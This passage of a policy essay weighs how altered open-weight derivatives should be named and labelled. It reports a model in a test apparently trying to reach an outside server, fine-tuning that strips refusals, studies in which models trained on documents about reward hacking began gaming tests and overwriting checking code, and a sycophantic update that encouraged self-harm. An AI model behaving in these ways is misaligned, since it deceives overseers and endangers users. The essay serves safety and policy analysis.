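After its first announcement, Cohere released the transcript, the raw token numbers and a script. Because Qwen's official weights are public, anyone can run the recorded conversation through them and multiply together the probabilities of each token in the upload command, without needing 300,000 runs. The same calculation works for a suspected derivative. If the command had a probability of one in 1,000 under the derivative and one in a billion under the original, the change to the weights would be the likely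 cause.

Even a perfect record of the file would not show what Alibaba intended. Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) puts the developer's name and the word "secretly" in its headline, though the article also calls Cohere a rival. Cohere acknowledges that the model may have learned the command from examples in its training. In that case the behaviour would still be Qwen's, but Alibaba would be responsible for careless training, not spying. Cornelißen points out that operators should block unapproved connections either way, a precaution that works whatever the model is called.

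### Does a spoiled name discourage safety work?

Economists have long made a similar argument about brands. Landes and Posner argued in *Trademark Law* (1987) that a trademark gives a company a reason to keep its quality consistent, but only if competitors can't freely put the same mark on worse goods. The same reasoning would apply to models if safety work costs money, developers do it partly for their reputation, and altered copies under the same name damage that reputation. Misattribution would then lead developers to spend less on safety.

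Suppose safety work on Heron costs c, and would bring its developer a benefit b in trust and sales if everyone who met "Heron" met the real one. If a share q of what people encounter under the name is altered, the work pays for itself roughly when

(1 − q)b > c

If the benefit is $10 million and the cost is $6 million, the developer stops gaining once altered copies make up 40% of the copies people encounter.

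Nobody knows q for any real model. The reputational damage may be small, since press coverage of the fakes in 2026 treated OpenAI and Alibaba as victims. Moonshot's Kimi Vendor Verifier is the best evidence that developers will spend money to defend a name. But it tests accuracy, which helps sell models more directly than caution does, so it is only a rough guide to how developers would treat safety.

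Protecting Heron's identity could also weaken its developer's incentive to make the model harder to alter. A developer embarrassed by altered copies has a reason to do this work, but it has less reason if it can dismiss every copy as "not Heron". One method is to remove harmful material from the training data. The UK AI Security Institute, working with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found that this made models resist hostile fine-tuning more than ten times as well as defences added after training did, without a significant loss of performance. The effect on incentives is too uncertain to be a strong argument for or against protection.

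### Can a false reputation shape the next model?

A more speculative argument is that misattribution could affect future models through their training data. Developers train new models on web text, which includes news and discussion about existing models, and models can learn to behave the way this text describes AI behaving. If reports blame Heron for what an altered copy did, a future Heron trained on those reports might become more like the altered copy.

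Experiments support the claim that descriptions can change a model's behaviour. Berglund and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that answers in German. When the researchers prompted a model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, even though the training text contained no German answers. Models did this only if the training text described the chatbot in many different wordings.

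In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on invented documents claiming that a real model, Claude, tends to reward-hack, meaning that it games a test instead of doing the task. The documents described the habit without demonstrating it, yet models trained on them became more likely to reward-hack. Further training like that used for commercial models removed the most serious behaviour, such as overwriting the code that checks the model's work, but some milder effects remained.

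The largest experiment used text about AI in general. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied the amount of training text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. In scenarios where the model chose between a safe and an unsafe action, adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of unsafe choices from 45% to 9%. Documents about misbehaving AI raised the rate, though by much less. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

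These results only partly support the safety argument. The experiments used large numbers of documents that all made the same point, while reports about one altered Heron would be a tiny fraction of a normal training set. A famous scandal might come closer to the experimental conditions, because hundreds of outlets would retell it in different words, and the Pangolin experiment needed that variety. Heron's developer could also filter such reports out or train against their effect. None of the three studies tested whether wrongly blaming a model makes its successor worse, and Casper and colleagues consider the general relation between training text and later behaviour still unclear.

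An accurate label would also prevent only part of the effect. "A stranger's altered version of Heron gave dangerous advice" still describes an AI misbehaving, and a model could learn from it about AI in general. The label could prevent the more specific lesson that Heron behaves this way. This is a modest reason to correct false reports, but it does not justify withholding true ones.

### Honest labels on dangerous models

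The simplest objection to protecting names is that harm comes from a model's behaviour, which a label doesn't change. If someone removes Heron's refusals and calls the result "Osprey, based on Heron-8B, refusals removed", Osprey will help with a weapon as readily as it would under any other name. On this view, work on names distracts from work on the weights.

The objection holds for people who want a dangerous model, but not for the clinic, which wants a cautious one. Labels and safer training address different risks. A developer who filters dangerous material out of the training data still needs a way for users to find the filtered model.

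Another objection is that the people most likely to do harm are also the least likely to label a model honestly. If only honest people comply, a labeling duty would burden them without making anyone else safer.

Careless labels make deliberate fakes harder to find. Suppose 1,000 models on a hub carry Heron's name without matching its release, and ten of them are deliberate fakes. An investigator who examines one at random has a 1% chance of finding a fake. If a labelling duty led 900 of the honest uploaders to rename their models, 100 mismatches would remain, and the chance would rise to 10%. The UK AI Security Institute similarly holds that techniques for tracing models may be useful even though people can get around them with some effort, just as fingerprints are useful in criminal investigations.

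### Control over names and control over critics

Researchers often need to alter a model to study it, and their results are useful only if they can name the model. A developer who controls the name can object to unwelcome findings, and few academics can afford a legal dispute. Giving developers that control could therefore make models less safe.

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) shows how much work is exposed to this risk. It reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned one of eight families of open models, and found that 258 needed access to the weights. In these papers, researchers created derivatives by fine-tuning, compressing or combining models, or by continuing their training. Nearly 90% of the papers had academic authors. The sample favoured highly cited papers, so it doesn't show what share of all research needs weights. It also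 doesn't include cases in which a developer used a name to block research.

A labelling duty avoids most of this problem. Someone who shows that Heron's refusals can be removed in ten minutes could publish the altered weights under a new name, state the parent model and describe the method. A good paper includes those details anyway. Someone who criticises a model could meet a similar duty by recording exactly which model they tested. Alibaba could obstruct a report like Cohere's if it could withhold permission to use the name "Qwen". Requiring only that Cohere identify the file and settings would instead make the report easier to check, including for Alibaba's critics.

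A developer could use even a duty to label as a pretext for demanding that the hub take down a researcher's model, by complaining that the description of the changes was incomplete. A short, honest description should therefore satisfy the rule, and the remedy for an incomplete one should be a correction.

### Disowning foreseeable misuse

If "Heron" means only the released weights, its developer can truthfully say that Heron never helped anyone build a weapon, even if a fine-tuned derivative did. But the developer may have known that anyone could remove Heron's refusals in minutes. A strict definition of identity would then let the developer take credit for Heron's good behaviour and escape blame for foreseeable harm.

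Giving a modified model a different name doesn't settle whether the original developer is responsible for it. A car maker can say that it didn't build a stolen and modified car, and still have to explain why the lock was so easy to break. This is a good reason for labels to include the parent model. The label "Osprey, made from Heron-8B by removing its refusals" gives a critic the evidence needed to hold Heron's developer to account, while "not Heron" alone would help the developer avoid the question.

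It also helps to know what the person who altered the model added. If Heron learned about weapons in detail during its original training and the alteration only removed its refusals, the dangerous knowledge came from the developer, whereas the hobbyist is the source of ForumMed's bad advice about chest pain if the model learned it from the hobbyist's forum posts. An investigator can often tell these cases apart by fine-tuning the original model on a small number of unrelated harmful requests and then testing it. If the knowledge appears right away, the original model probably already had it.

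Developers can run that test before release. The UK AI Security Institute calls it crucial to measure what an open-weight model can do after hostile fine-tuning. Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data. Casper and colleagues report that filtering out whole areas of science seems to give lasting protection, but that filtering for simpler tendencies such as toxicity does not, and that one attempt at filtering for gpt-oss had little effect. A developer who tested altered versions and published the results has a much stronger case that others are responsible for the remaining misuse.

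### When the developer changes the model

The arguments about test results and tracing don't depend on who changed the weights. If Heron's developer quietly replaced the model behind its own "heron-8b" service, the clinic's tests would be just as out of date as if a stranger had done it.

One example is OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. According to Casper and colleagues, outside evaluators found only after the update's release that it also encouraged self-harm. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. OpenAI had already made several major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness under the same name. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future.

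Values can also shift in the other direction. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) found in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* that GPT-4 answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions in March 2023 and 5% in June. They could measure this because OpenAI offered dated versions of the model. Miller and colleagues note that once a developer withdraws an old version, nobody can repeat the research that used it.

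A developer may decide what its own model's name refers to, so a silent update is not passing off. It still violates the half of identity integrity that requires people to label changed versions. A developer who asks others to label their changes should therefore give each of its own versions a distinct number or date, say what changed, and keep old versions available long enough for customers to test the new one. The developer may have to release an urgent safety fix before explaining it, but should still explain it afterward.

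This duty matters most for hosted models, because their customers get the new version whether they want it or not. If the developer of an open-weight model posts a new file, people can keep the old one.

### Weights, characters and the model's own interest

If Heron's identity lay in its careful character, a different model trained to imitate that character might deserve the name more than an altered copy of Heron's weights. *Some models don't identify with their official name* makes a similar argument about personas that move easily between models, but acknowledges that the argument is weaker for personas closely tied to their original weights. It predicts that well-specified, consistent personas will transfer best. Such transfer may already be happening on a large scale. The survey mentions Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 accounts to collect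 over 16 million exchanges with Claude for training.

For safety purposes, weights are a better basis for a model's name than character. Anyone can compare two weight files, but two models that seem to share a character in ordinary conversation may act differently in the one case in 100,000 that matters. Models' own answers don't help settle the question. When the survey's researcher pressed the Kimi models, one wrote that its identity lay in its weights, training data and architecture, and another wrote that it couldn't inspect its weights to find out who it was.

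A persona's claim to a name is different from an interest in keeping that name. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models, partly because they might have preferences that matter morally. That is a reason to keep the original model, but an altered copy doesn't threaten the original's existence. Neither source covers whether a false reputation could wrong a model, as it can a person.

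### Three policies

The choice is between leaving names to existing law, requiring everyone to label changes, and giving developers control over who uses a name.

| | No special protection | Duty to label changes | Developer control over names |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a fine-tuner may publish | Anything that existing law allows | Any change, under a new name, with the parent and the change stated | The developer's name only with permission |
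| A clinic looking for Heron | Has to check every file | Can recognise honest derivatives by name | Sees fewer similar names |
| Tracing a fault | Depends on voluntary records | Easier, because the parent is on record | Harder if people stop mentioning the parent |
| Research and criticism | Free | Free, with a short description of changes | At risk from refusals and legal threats |
| Deliberate impostors | Hard to tell from careless uploaders | Easier to spot | Easier to remove, if the developer can find them |
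| Silent changes by the developer | Allowed | Not allowed, if the duty also binds developers | Allowed |

The strongest argument against special protection is that fraud and trademark law already cover the worst conduct, and nobody has documented a case in which a derivative with altered values did harm under the original model's name. New rules could be wasted effort if the harm is rare. But labeling a derivative takes little effort. Although no law required it, the maker of *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next FP6-INT8*, a third-party conversion, states in a few lines on its page that it was made from Qwen's official eight-bit release, not the full-precision weights, and lists the precision of each part.

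Developer control would also let developers block names that are truthful but confusing, such as "Heron-8B-uncensored", though trademark law already offers some help with these. But it would give developers a power over researchers and honest fine-tuners that the safety arguments don't justify, since truthfully saying which model a derivative came from misleads nobody about test results and makes faults easier to trace.

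A duty to label changes is the best of the three options, provided it also binds the original developer. Hubs could apply it more cheaply than courts by asking uploaders to name the parent model and describe their changes. Stronger control would be easier to justify if researchers found that users regularly mistake clearly labelled derivatives for the original, or that altered copies had led developers to cut their safety work.
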